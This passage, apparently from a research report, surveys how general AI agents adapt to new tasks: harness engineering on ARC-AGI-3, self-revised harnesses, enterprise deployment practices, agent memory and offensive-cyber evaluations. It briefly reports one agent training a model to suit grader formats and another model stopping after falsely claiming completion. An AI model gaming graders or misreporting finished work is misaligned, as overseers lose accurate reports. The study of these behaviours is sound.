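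Scores cannot go above 100%, however, and the general agent had already reached 91% with the stronger model. A fairer measure is the share of the remaining shortfall that specialisation removes, and by this measure stronger models gained more from a specialised harness. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the general agent was 65 points short of 100%, and the specialised agent removed 28% of that shortfall. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the general agent was 9 points short, and the specialised agent removed 76%. Schema likewise removed about 75% of the shortfall for Claude Opus 4.8 and 98% for Claude Fable 5.

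Astra's results support the expectation better. In the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% on the semi-private games at every effort setting, with no code or instructions written for games. Earlier models needed Schema or Rodionov's specialised agent to score that high even on the easier public set. A better model has therefore made almost all the game-specific software unnecessary on ARC-AGI-3, but the general harness still added 36 points to Astra's score at maximum effort.

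A newer model in a simple general harness can also outperform an older model in a specialised one. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 89.6% in Rodionov's simplest general agent, while GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort scored 71.1% in the specialised agent.

The strongest models have so little left to gain on ARC-AGI-3 that it can no longer show how much specialised software would help them. The engineering tasks leave more room for improvement. In Claude Code, Opus 5.5 met 91% of the requirements on an average part of a design, but only 41% of the parts met every requirement for safety and feasibility. Software that checked each design against the building codes before submission, much as Schema checks a program against past moves, might catch many of these errors. Somebody would first have to turn the codes into checks, and Han and colleagues did not test such a harness.

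## Whether models can do the adaptation work themselves

People designed the specialised harnesses in these experiments, even where a model wrote much of the code. If a model can also do the designing, a system may still need engineering for every new task, but humans no longer have to do it. The work consists of building a harness, revising it based on results, and judging whether the revision helped. Current models can build a working harness unaided, though some play very badly. Their revisions tend to help on the tasks the models practised on, but much less on other tasks, unless strict rules determine which revisions are kept.

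### Twenty-seven harnesses without human edits

Lehmann and Vahdati gave seven models the job of writing a program that could play any ARC-AGI-3 game. Two of the models worked at two levels of reasoning effort, which made nine combinations, and each combination started from scratch three times, for 27 independent runs. The same model wrote the harness and then played the games through it. A run had four steps:

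1. The model worked in OpenCode, a general coding harness, with Python, a description of the game interface and a way to call the model during play. It had no internet access and no example of a solution. Its instructions asked for high scores and economical use of computing.
2. A short trial on two games checked that the program ran. If it failed, the model could repair it up to ten times.
3. The harness played five development games. The model then received the code, the record of play, the scores and the costs, and could change anything or leave the harness as it was.
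4. The revised harness played the same five games, and the model revised it a second time on the basis of those results.

All three versions from each run also played 20 other public games, and the models never saw those results. The average scores on these held-out games, in per cent, were:

| Model and effort | First version | After two revisions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 82.9 | 94.4 | +11.4 |
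| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 42.0 | 41.9 | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 31.3 | 40.0 | +8.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 26.2 | 28.6 | +2.4 |
| Claude Fable 5, high | 21.1 | 23.8 | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 11.7 | 15.4 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 4.2 | 0.7 | −3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| Average | 24.5 | 27.3 | +2.8 |

### The harness adaptation gap

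To measure how much of an improvement is confined to the practice tasks, Lehmann and Vahdati define the harness adaptation gap:

gap = improvement on development tasks − improvement on held-out tasks

Two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the development games and by 2.80 on the held-out games, a gap of 5.62 points (95% confidence interval 1.78 to 9.77). About two thirds of the apparent improvement therefore did not carry over to new games. The first versions had scored about the same on both sets (26.1% and 24.5%), so the gap opened during revision.

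The interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may have done nothing on average or may have been quite useful. With 27 runs, the experiment could reliably detect only average changes of about 6.5 points or more. Detecting a change of three points would take about 126 runs and cost about $85,000.

The experiment cost at least $18,129 at list prices, and most of that went to testing the harnesses rather than writing them. Playing the games to score the harnesses cost $16,130, while the models' work in writing, repairing and revising them cost $1,352, or about $50 per run.

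Some of the revisions made a large difference. On the held-out games, nine runs gained more than five points, three lost more than five, and the other 15 changed by less. Small changes mean little, because one unchanged harness scored from 43% to 55% in ten runs of the same 20 games. But when Lehmann and Vahdati retested one of the largest gains and one of the largest losses three times each, both held up, at about +31 and −17 points.

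The large gain came from a Sol harness that had often reached its own limit of 100 decisions per game. Among other changes, the model raised the limit to 120 and made the harness describe the shapes of objects and remember completed levels. In another run, Sol replaced a continuing conversation with separate calls that carried only a short notebook. The score fell from 44% to 22%, and the cost per game fell from $31 to $7. Loss of memory plausibly caused the lower score, since memory mattered a lot in other harnesses for these games, but several things changed at once. The instruction to use computing economically may have encouraged the switch to separate calls.

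### Choosing which version to keep

All 54 revisions changed the code, although the models could have kept the previous version. The smallest revision added or removed 84 lines, and the median was 449. Lehmann and Vahdati take this as a sign that the models do not recognise when to leave a harness alone.

The experiment's design also made that hard to recognise. A model could not play the development games while revising, had to submit each new version before anyone scored it, and never received the score of its final version. A human engineer would normally run the old and new versions side by side and return to the old one if the new one did worse.

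Lehmann and Vahdati later tried a simple rule of this kind, which uses whichever of a run's three versions did best on the development games. The rule kept the first version in nine runs. It raised the held-out gain from 2.80 to 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68, and reduced the number of runs that ended worse than they began from 12 to 5. They wrote the rule after seeing most of the held-out scores, so it still needs a fresh test. Its 1.7-point advantage over always using the last version is also too small to rely on.

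Even choosing the version of each harness with the highest held-out score would not have helped much more, since the average gain would have been 6.13 points. For a larger gain, the models would have had to write better revisions.

### Astra, Opus 5 and human-steered harnesses

The three harnesses Astra built had final held-out scores between 92.6% and 97.6%. A model can therefore build a harness that plays unfamiliar games almost perfectly, without human edits. However, Astra also scores above 96% on harder, hidden games in a general harness, so it had little need to build its own.

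Claude Opus 5 is a better test of harness design, because its score depends much more on the harness. At extra-high effort, it averaged 39.95% on the 20 held-out games with harnesses it built itself, and scored 100% with Tycho, a harness that Lehmann and Vahdati had developed earlier with a colleague. Models may have written code for Tycho, but people steered its development.

Human steering does not account for the whole difference. Tycho's developers chose among four versions by testing an older Claude model on all 25 public games, including the 20 held out here. Tycho also called Opus 5 about 600 times per game, while the self-built harnesses called it about 18 times and otherwise relied on code written in advance. The models had been told to economise, but spending more was not enough without a much better design, which Sol did not find. Two of Sol's own first versions cost $31 and $38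 per game and scored about 44%, whereas in Retrodict, another human-steered harness, Sol scored 99.9% at about $26 per game, although at a higher effort setting.

Because each model played through its own harness, a low score could come from a poorly built harness or from poor play. Lehmann and Vahdati separated the two causes by having some models play through other models' harnesses. When Terra and Luna played through Sol's harnesses, they scored only 1 to 6 points more than through their own, so weak play was limiting their scores. When Sol played through Sonnet's harnesses, it scored about 25 points less than through its own, so Sonnet's harnesses themselves were poor.

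### Building larger systems from simple code

*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a wider range of building work. It gave 11 agents six jobs from AI development, such as training a small language model, writing the software that serves a large model to its users, and writing a coding harness. For each job, an agent had some simple starting code, 4 to 12 hours, and no internet access. The paper compared each result with an established system built by people, on the same hardware.

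Each agent's overall score is the average, across six jobs, of its score divided by the human-built system's score, so 1 means parity. Opus 5.5 in Claude Code reached 1.25, and the other ten agents averaged 0.60. Opus 5.5 beat the human-built system on five jobs and roughly matched it on the sixth. Its largest ratio, 1.82, was for preparing a small model for later reinforcement learning, where it had trained the model to finish its answers in the formats the graders accepted. Without that job, its average would be 1.14.

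In the harness job, Opus 5.5 was the only agent whose harness beat the human-built one, Claude Code, scoring 0.468 to 0.438. Zhou and colleagues ran each harness with three different models on three tasks that involved writing fast code for AI chips and two that involved fixing bugs. Opus 5.5's harness fixed bugs in three of six attempts and Claude Code in two. One fix is worth 0.067 points, more than twice the margin, so the result is close to a tie.

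Some of the harnesses worked well with one model and badly with another. The harness that GPT-6.1 Sol wrote scored 0.435 with one Chinese model, GLM 5.3, but only 0.072 with another, MiniMax M3. This was mainly because the harness let MiniMax M3 stop after falsely reporting that it had finished. A human tester might have caught this by trying a few models.

Matching Claude Code after six hours' work is still impressive, since Anthropic's engineers have developed it over a long period. But Claude Code was built for many kinds of programming, whereas the agents knew what kinds of task their harnesses would face. The results also vary between runs. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the task of serving a large model at different effort settings, Opus 5.5 beat the human-built system at medium, extra-high and maximum effort but not at low or high.

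*Singularity-Bench* mostly tests how well agents build systems. The agents revised their systems as they worked, but the benchmark scores only the final result. Zhou and colleagues did find some evidence about judging revisions in Opus 5.5's work records. Opus 5.5 measured performance before choosing a design and used selection rules it had fixed in advance, such as choosing among versions of a trained model by their results on tasks it had set aside. The models in the ARC-AGI-3 experiment could not do this with their harnesses.

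### Improving a harness that already works

Models can improve a basic harness, and the improvement can carry over to unseen tasks of the same kind. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) scored 111 runs in which a model revised a harness for one of four kinds of task. The model could study failures on one set of tasks and compare versions on a second. It then submitted one version for a final test on a third set it had never seen. The gain is the share of the original shortfall that the revision removes.

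On questions about office documents, Claude Opus 5 raised the score from 34% with the original harness to about 76%, closing 63% of the gap to a perfect score. On command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, it closed between 18% and 29% of the gap. GPT-5.6 Terra's gains were too small to distinguish from zero on two of the four kinds of task.

Ursekar and colleagues deliberately made the original harnesses crude, no better than the weakest public ones, and one did not work at all. Much of the improvement was therefore catching up with ordinary practice. They also found that a model's best score during its search was usually higher than its harness's score on the final test, the same kind of overestimate as in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

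In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether revising a harness improves scores more than letting the model try a task several times. On Terminal-Bench, three models averaged 68.2% with a simple harness. When each model made five attempts at a task and picked the one it judged best, the average rose to 72.3%. When the same budget was used to run and revise the harness, without information on which attempts had passed, the average was 67.4%, slightly below that of the simple harness.

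Repeated attempts take extra work on every task, while a better harness would keep helping without it. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested whether revisions carry over to new tasks. This time they let the revising model see the test results on 45 tasks and used ten more to choose the best version. On the remaining 34 tasks, the average was 63.2% with both the original and the revised harness.

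The two studies disagree about Terminal-Bench, possibly because their agents started at different levels. In Ursekar and colleagues' experiment, the agent began at 24%, so there was a lot to fix. Wang and colleagues' models already solved most tasks with only a command line, and the tasks they still failed may have been beyond the models' abilities. Ursekar and colleagues also used some newer models to do the revising. On the office documents, the gain rose from 0.03 to 0.49 over five successive GPT releases, so GPT models, at least, seem to be getting better at improving a harness.

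### Where automatic revision helped

Stricter rules about which revisions to make and keep can turn the adaptation gap around. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, let Claude Opus 4.8 revise a harness over many rounds under four main rules:

- Each revision may contain only a limited number of changes, and fewer in later rounds.
- Before a new version is scored, a model reads it and rejects any change that contains names, values or answers from the practice tasks.
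- A new version may not score below the best one so far by more than the score normally varies by chance.
- Extra computing has to bring a correspondingly higher score.

The practice tasks were 120 pieces of legal work. Xia and colleagues then ran the final harness, unchanged, on three other benchmarks of office work:

| Harness | Practice tasks | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 39.7 |
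| Revised without the rules | 92.8 | 40.3 |
| Revised under the rules | 90.5 | 43.6 |

Without the rules, the score rose by 3.4 points on the practice tasks and 0.6 on the others, a gap of 2.8 points. With them, it rose by 1.1 and 3.9, a gap of −2.8. The original harness was already near the maximum on the legal tasks, so the gains on the two sets of tasks are not strictly comparable, but the rules plainly improved transfer. Removing the rules for accepting a version did more damage than removing the limits on what the model could propose, so judging revisions well seems to have mattered at least as much as writing good ones.

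The final harness used 55% more computing than the original, which may explain some of its gain. Extra computing cannot explain its advantage over the harness revised without rules, which used even more. Xia and colleagues also applied the method to coding and engineering design. On a benchmark not used to revise it, the revised harness scored 1.8 points higher in coding and 4.3 points higher in engineering design. People designed the rules, but the same method worked in all three fields, so nobody had to design a harness for each.

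Automatic revision also helped when the harness had to work only for the task at hand. Wang and colleagues let models rewrite their harness while playing an ARC-AGI-3 game, and compared this with a fixed harness with the same budget of 2,000 actions. Claude Opus 4.8's average over the 25 public games rose from 43.3% to 77.5%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1% to 38.2%. The researchers had switched off the notes that the original, human-designed harness lets a model keep, so part of this gain came from replacing them. With only the notes restored, Opus 4.8 scored 59.3%. The other 18 points came from letting it also write its own tools and instructions, such as a program that lists what changed between two screens.

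The gains were smaller on five longer strategy and simulation games, including NetHack and a theme-park simulator. Opus 4.8's average rose from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4's from 45.9 to 49.8, though each model did slightly worse in one or two games.

These games suit automatic revision because progress in them can be measured continuously and the models have plenty of room to improve. A harness for a single game can also exploit that game's peculiarities, which would count as overfitting if the harness were meant for other games too. Similarly, a company that wants an agent for one stable job may benefit from a harness that fits the job closely, but it would have to pay for another round of revision when the job changed.

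### What people still supplied

The ARC-AGI-3 games in these experiments are public, so some models' training data may have included them. This could have raised the scores of the harnesses the models built. It is less likely to explain the adaptation gap, because the development and held-out games were equally public.

Two revisions are also very few compared with the 20 to 40 rounds that Xia and colleagues' harnesses went through, and good changes may need more rounds to accumulate. But more rounds give a model more chances to fit its harness to the practice games. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, the gap was 4.13 points after one revision and 5.62 after two, although the increase could be due to chance. One more round for all 27 runs would have cost about $5,200.

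In all the successful cases, people had also supplied practice tasks and a way to score every attempt automatically. Revision worked worst when the model had to judge its own attempts. Without test results, GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Many real tasks have no automatic score, so even if a model writes the whole harness, someone still has to collect realistic practice cases and decide what counts as a good result.

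## The human work of adapting a general model to a real job

A benchmark comes with test cases, scoring and access to whatever an agent needs. In a workplace, people have to provide these and explain how the company does its work. Teams that run agents in production mostly leave the model unchanged and work on everything around it. A capable new employee would need much of the same help. The rest of the help makes up for weaknesses in current systems, especially that they retain little of what they learn on the job.

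### The parts of adaptation

| Part | What a capable new employee needs | What current agents need as well |
|---|---|---|
| Access to systems and data | Accounts, and someone to explain where things are | Connections that software can use, where a program expects a person with a mouse |
| Local knowledge | Manuals, and some weeks of watching and asking | Written versions of what colleagues know but never wrote down, supplied again in every session |
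| Tools | The company's ordinary programs | Simplified versions of those programs, often with a fixed order of steps |
| Tests of quality | A trial period and spot checks | A set of past cases with agreed answers, for use after every change of model or prompt |
| Permissions | Limits on what they may approve | Tighter limits, such as permission to read records but not change them |
| Human review | Close supervision that soon relaxes | Review that continues until somebody can show it is unnecessary |

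The total hours spent deploying a model overstate how badly it transfers, because some of them go to work that has little to do with transfer, such as setting up access and permissions. Even an expert claims handler cannot pay a claim without a login, and most employers limit what a newcomer may approve. An expert would also have to be told some local facts, such as a company's £5,000 approval limit.

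Tests of quality are better evidence about transfer. An employer hires an accountant based on qualifications and past jobs, because people who do the work well at one firm usually do it well at the next. Companies can't safely assume this of an agent, so each has to test it on its own cases. Better transfer would reduce this testing but not eliminate it, because one agent may repeat the same mistake across thousands of cases.

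The way people supply local knowledge also matters. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers in industry worked with a coding agent on two days. They did not benefit from it, even though a model had performed key steps of their tasks in earlier research. Outcomes also varied with a small difference in set-up, namely whether developers had to call up stored instructions themselves or the agent automatically used a description of the project.

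### What teams with deployed agents do

The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom reported on systems in production or pilot use. Respondents could skip questions, so the percentages below come from smaller groups.

Fourteen of the 20 teams used models without further training. Five fine-tuned a model, at least for some clients, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. The teams said they avoided training because it takes a lot of work and they have to repeat it when the provider replaces the model. Prompt writing was mostly manual. Of 53 survey respondents, 34% wrote prompts entirely by hand, 45% wrote them with a model's help, and 9% used software that optimises prompts automatically.

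Most of the agents had limited autonomy. In 68% of 60 systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, one agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each step but cannot change the order.

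People also did most of the checking. Among 31 respondents, 74% had people check outputs, 52% used another model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules, and many combined methods. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no test set of their own and relied on user feedback or on comparing versions in live use. Two teams that did collect test data spent months gathering and labelling it. Another team adjusted its agent by hand for each client.

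The models may have been capable of more than these practices suggest. Pan and colleagues found that teams deliberately gave up some capability for control, as a bank might with a very able new employee. The teams were also using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, which are now more than a year old. But the study covers only projects that reached at least a pilot, and the researchers found most of them through their own professional networks. Projects that failed earlier may have needed more adaptation than their teams could manage.

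A smaller study suggests that companies' production use of agents still trails their experiments. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about agents in software engineering. All the practices in production were at levels 1 to 3 on a six-level maturity scale. Four companies had reached higher levels in experiments.

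Further training can help a company with enough data. Google adapted its Gemini model to its internal software engineering, and *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and Thakur, 2026) reports a blind comparison across 29,000 developers. Developers using the adapted model needed 23% fewer iterations per turn, and the survival rate of its code was about 17% higher. Local data therefore supplied something that a strong general model still lacked. But Google owns both the model and a huge record of its engineers' work, and few other companies have either.

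Adaptation also needs upkeep. Prompts and tests become tailored to one model's behavior, and one team in Pan and colleagues' study kept using old models because newer ones broke its workflow.

### Four months for one customer

Published measurements of the engineering time each new domain takes are very scarce. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the research, notes that evidence from documented engineering and operational settings is generally scarce. In one case at Oracle, a single engineer took four months to deliver a system that turns plain-language questions into database queries. The engineer trained more than 100 variants of small add-ons to a model and ran 200 evaluations.

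Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, used the records of that project to test whether agents could do the engineer's job. A forward-deployed engineer works inside a customer's organisation, finds out what it needs and builds it. In the first phase, a model played a customer who opened with a vague request, then answered the agent's questions using a list of 17 known requirements. Across 15 models, the agents recovered 60% of the requirements missing from the opening request, and the strongest recovered just over 80%. Some of the loss came after the customer had answered, because the agents left 21% of the disclosed facts out of their final documents. One agent recovered 82% of the requirements but omitted the limit on response time. These percentages are approximate, because a model scored the results and agreed with human checkers on only 71%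 of the recovery labels.

In the second phase, agents received the requirements and had to deliver a working system. It had to answer at least 60% of a public test set correctly, produce no more than ten invalid queries on 100 real customer questions, and answer within 15 seconds in 90% of cases on ordinary processors. Two of eight runs met all three targets, as did the human engineer's system, which was more accurate than either. A run by Grok 4.7 scored 75.8% on the public test, close to the engineer's 79.9%, but its system produced 13 invalid queries on the customer's questions, compared with six for the engineer's, a problem the public test had not revealed.

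The four-month figure covers one engineer working for one customer, and Liu and colleagues do not report how much of that time went to access, requirements, training and testing. The customer also wanted a small model that could run on cheap hardware. A team that prompted a large commercial model instead might have finished much sooner.

AI companies are paying for more of this labour. Liu and colleagues cite OpenAI's new deployment company, which started in May 2026 with more than $4 billion, and Anthropic's plan to spend $100 million on training 10,000 deployment engineers by the end of 2027. Both companies evidently expect customers to need human help for some time. These sums do not show whether each customer needs more or less help than before, because the number of customers is also growing.

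### Workers with little context and workers with much

Local knowledge also affects how to read time horizons. METR times professionals who are new to the tasks, so it recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours. Someone who knows the project may be much faster.

Suppose a change to a billing program takes a freelancer two hours and the program's regular maintainer 20 minutes. An agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of making the change, so its horizon is only 20 minutes when measured in the maintainer's time. The ratio between the two people's times will differ from task to task, and it should be largest where most of the work is finding out how things are done.

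Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messy tasks. Doubling an agent's time horizon does not double the amount of work a company can automate. METR points out that the agent may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to resolve.

A freelancer learns the work over time, but an agent that retains nothing between jobs has to be briefed for each one. If each briefing takes 15 minutes and the job comes up 200 times a year, the briefings take 50 hours. The agent also loses any corrections, so it repeats the same mistakes and the reviewer has to keep checking for them. In a February 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel said that models do "a seven-out-of-ten job" of picking clips from a transcript for his podcast, but that he cannot help them improve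 over time as he could an employee.

Training a model for each small task in a job is rarely worthwhile. Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her this was a textbook problem and easy to train for, but her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and the next small task would need another round of training. A human assistant would learn both the laboratory's slides and the next task from a few remarks.

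### Whether long context and written notes are enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the same interview with Patel that AI may not need lasting learning to do most of this work. He said an engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model reads the code into its context, the text it can take into account at one time, and starts work. A million tokens corresponds to days or weeks of human reading. He thinks this, together with the broad skills from training, could be enough for trillions of dollars in revenue.

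Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code itself is a written record of most of what a newcomer has to learn. For a job like video editing, Amodei suggested that an agent could study past edits and ask the staff questions. Their disagreement therefore depends partly on whether agents can learn things from people who have never written them down. The Oracle experiment is discouraging because the simulated customer knew all 17 requirements and would have answered any relevant question.

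Giving an agent more context can make it perform worse. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) tested agents on form-filling office tasks. Agents that kept their full history completed 71% of the tasks, while agents that discarded older material completed 79% at much lower cost. Amodei attributes such losses to engineering, for example to using a model with longer texts than it was trained on. Each task took a single session, so the results do not show what would happen with months of accumulated history.

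Instead of keeping everything, an agent can keep notes. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this in *Learning on the Job* with 97 simulated banking-service requests, each attempted four times. The model's weights stayed fixed, but after each attempt the agent could write down a rule for later use. With Mistral Large, the agent succeeded 1.6 times as often as one without notes when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often when it also saw the correct actions after a failure. With these corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. Both comparison agents could already search about 700 policy documents, so the notes helped beyond what the documents alone provided.

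The company behind the study sells a memory system, and the study retested its agents on the same 97 requests. The result shows that notes preserve a correction, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a lesson from one request helps with a different one. Notes written by one model also helped another. Mistral Large gained 22 percentage points from Claude's notes, and Claude gained 7 from Mistral's. A company that fine-tunes a model loses the benefit of that tuning when it switches to another model.

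With current methods, training a model on past experience can work less well than letting it look that experience up in notes. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) compared the two approaches for an embodied agent, meaning one that acts in a physical or simulated space. The agent that looked up past experience succeeded about 49% of the time, and the agent trained on it about 26%. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance, though it covers only one kind of agent and one training method.

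Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, accept that notes are the right choice for products today, because people can inspect and delete them. They object to calling this learning. Someone who writes a lesson in a diary has to look it up at the right moment, while someone who has absorbed the lesson can use it anywhere. They support this with a theorem about new combinations of familiar things. Let a be the model's accuracy on combinations that its notes do not cover, and assume it gets all the covered ones right. To reach a target accuracy T, the notes must cover at least this share of all combinations:

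(T − a) / (1 − a)

Fifty insurance clauses form 1,225 pairs, and the clauses in each pair can affect each other. If the model gets 60% of unfamiliar pairs right and the target is 90%, the notes must cover (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 75% of the pairs, which is 919 examples. A system that learned the underlying rule could need far fewer, depending on how simple the rule is. But if the model already gets 90% of unfamiliar pairs right by reasoning, it needs no examples. A single note that states the rule might raise it to that level. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how well leading models handle unfamiliar combinations in real jobs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that existing comparisons between notes and training have produced conflicting results, and that nobody has compared the two on leading models with equal computing.

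*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to real jobs, with 120 sequences of five related assignments from 89 professional roles. Agents keep their notes and skills from one assignment to the next, but their weights stay fixed. With feedback and a second attempt, the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the sequences. Across 17 systems, feedback and the second attempt added a median of 5.3 percentage points. Low scores do not necessarily mean poor learning, because the assignments are hard and one failure ends the sequence. Erasing the notes between assignments and measuring the drop in scores would show how much the agents had gained from experience.

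The two sides also disagree about how soon AI systems will achieve lasting learning. Amodei saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two, while Patel wrote in December 2025 that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

### An illustrative case: a claims agent at a second insurer

Imagine an agent that checks medical claims for one insurer. It reads each claim, looks up the policy, decides whether the treatment is covered, and recommends payment or passes the claim to a person. A second insurer wants the same service. The case is invented, but it shows where the work would fall:

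| Part | What carries over | What people must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Code for reading common kinds of document | Connections to the second insurer's claims and policy records |
| Local knowledge | Medical terms and general insurance principles | Policy wordings, exclusions and unwritten customs |
| Tools | The general harness and the calculator for payments | Forms, treatment codes and payment rules |
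| Tests | Scoring software and a method for choosing cases | Past claims with answers that the second insurer's experts accept |
| Permissions | The design of the limits | The amounts, the privacy agreements and the list of who may approve what |
| Review | The screen on which staff check recommendations | Training for the staff and rules for which claims they see |

Somebody needs to sort the first insurer's notes, because a rule that is correct there, such as physiotherapy requiring a doctor's referral, may be wrong at the second. An experienced employee who changed jobs would expect such differences and ask about them, but the agent might confidently apply the old rule unless somebody removed it.

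Preparing the new tests could take longer than building the new connections. Suppose the second insurer wants 95% confidence that the agent makes mistakes on fewer than 2% of claims. The agent would have to process about 150 randomly chosen test claims without a mistake, because an agent with a 2% error rate would do that only about 5% of the time (0.98^150 ≈ 0.05). At half an hour of expert time per claim, writing the correct answers alone would take 75 hours. The insurer could reuse the test on a later model with little extra work, but new policy wordings would require new answers.

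The test also has to cover the whole job on the second insurer's screens. *AutoOnboarder* (Arora and Liu, 2026) cites an experiment on requests to insurers for approval of genetic tests. Leading models were right 91% of the time when asked directly whether a patient's record contained an error, but when they had to fill in the form through a web browser, they noticed fewer than 0.5% of the errors and submitted the faulty requests. An agent can do part of the adaptation, but the results vary. When Arora and Liu had one agent adapt another three times from the same 20 example cases, the adapted agent scored 0.20, 0.32 and 0.50 out of 1.

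A person moving between the two insurers would also need a login, the new policy wordings and a spending limit, and would probably have a supervisor for the first few weeks. Better transfer would mainly remove the need for the special connections, much of the testing and the sorting of old notes. Some of that work will shrink anyway if a third insurer uses the same claims software as the second, because the connections will already exist, but the third insurer will still have its own policies and past claims.

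## General agents and purpose-built systems on cyber tasks

Offensive cyber operations are a hard test of transfer because no two computer networks are alike, and an intruder has to work out how a company's network is set up without help while its staff try to stop them. They are also a useful test because people have built systems for them with every level of task-specific engineering, from machines made for a single contest to a general coding agent with a short prompt. General agents have caught up with specialised ones on short exercises since 2024, but there is less evidence about how they compare on whole networks.

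### What an operation demands

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) uses a standard security model that divides an attack into seven stages, from studying the target, through getting in and keeping control, to taking or damaging what the attacker came for. The stages require different skills. Finding a flaw in a program is close to debugging, choosing a route through a network is planning, and staying unnoticed takes some idea of what the defenders are watching.

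Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote 50 new challenges covering several of these stages and gave them to Gemini 2.0 Flash. It solved eight of the ten easiest, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. They also found that existing tests concentrated on finding and exploiting flaws and mostly left out how attackers avoid detection and keep access.

Being good at each skill separately is not enough to carry out a cyber operation. Irregular, a company that tests leading models, wrote in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* in late 2025 that an operation also requires keeping to a plan over thousands of interactions, remembering the network and everything already tried, and recognising a dead end. Models of that time usually got individual commands right but were poor at deciding what to try next.

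Small error rates compound over long sequences of steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes an exercise with 32 steps. An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time and cannot recover from a failure would finish all 32 only 19% of the time (0.95^32). If it could retry each failed step once, it would finish 92% of the time, so recovering from mistakes helps far more than a slightly better first attempt. On a defended network, however, each failed attempt also risks detection.

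In other ways the domain suits current models well. The work consists of text and code, the web has many worked solutions to practice exercises, and an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt has succeeded. The ARC Prize Foundation expects developers to automate fields through training, without much transfer, under conditions close to these. A high score on cyber tasks is therefore weaker evidence of transfer than their difficulty suggests.

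### Two contests for purpose-built systems

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, has run two contests for fully automatic security systems. The earlier one, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–2016, produced the first systems that could find, exploit and patch software flaws without human help, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the winning entry in the later contest. Those first systems relied on techniques such as fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs, and symbolic execution, which works out mathematically which inputs lead to which paths through the program.

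DARPA had made the problem much simpler than real security work. The programs were small and ran on a computer architecture designed for the contest. Like the chess program Stockfish, each entry was built for one narrow task, and success on that task did not show that the entry could handle ordinary software.

In the AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025), teams built systems to find and repair flaws that the organisers had inserted into real open-source software. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call it the largest competition so far for such systems. The teams combined commercial language models with other tools. Points depended on finding a flaw, proving that it existed and repairing it, with credit for speed and accuracy. Teams could work on their systems beforehand for as long as the rules allowed, but they could not intervene during the contest, as the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025),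 explains.

At the semi-final in August 2024, the competing systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 (DARPA, 2024). The finalists then had a year to improve their systems. In the final, the systems searched 54 million lines of code, found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

DARPA has published two sets of percentages for the final. The presentation lists 77% of all 70 flaws as found and 61% as patched. The results announcement lists 86% and 68%, up from 37% and 25% at the semi-final. The higher figures for the final fit a total of 63 flaws, so DARPA may have left out seven. The improvement is large by either count, though the software and the planted flaws changed between the two rounds.

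Running the systems cost about $152 per successful task, excluding development. The seven finalist teams spent $359,000 on computing and model use in the final, including $82,000 on the language models. Development took up to two years, and DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every team $50,000 in model credits, according to *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* from ARPA-H, the health research agency that supported the contest.

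Every finalist had built a specialised system, so the contest cannot show how a general coding agent with a short prompt would have done on the same software. The contest also tested defensive work. Finding flaws matters to attackers too, but no system had to enter an unfamiliar network or avoid detection.

### A software layer for whole networks

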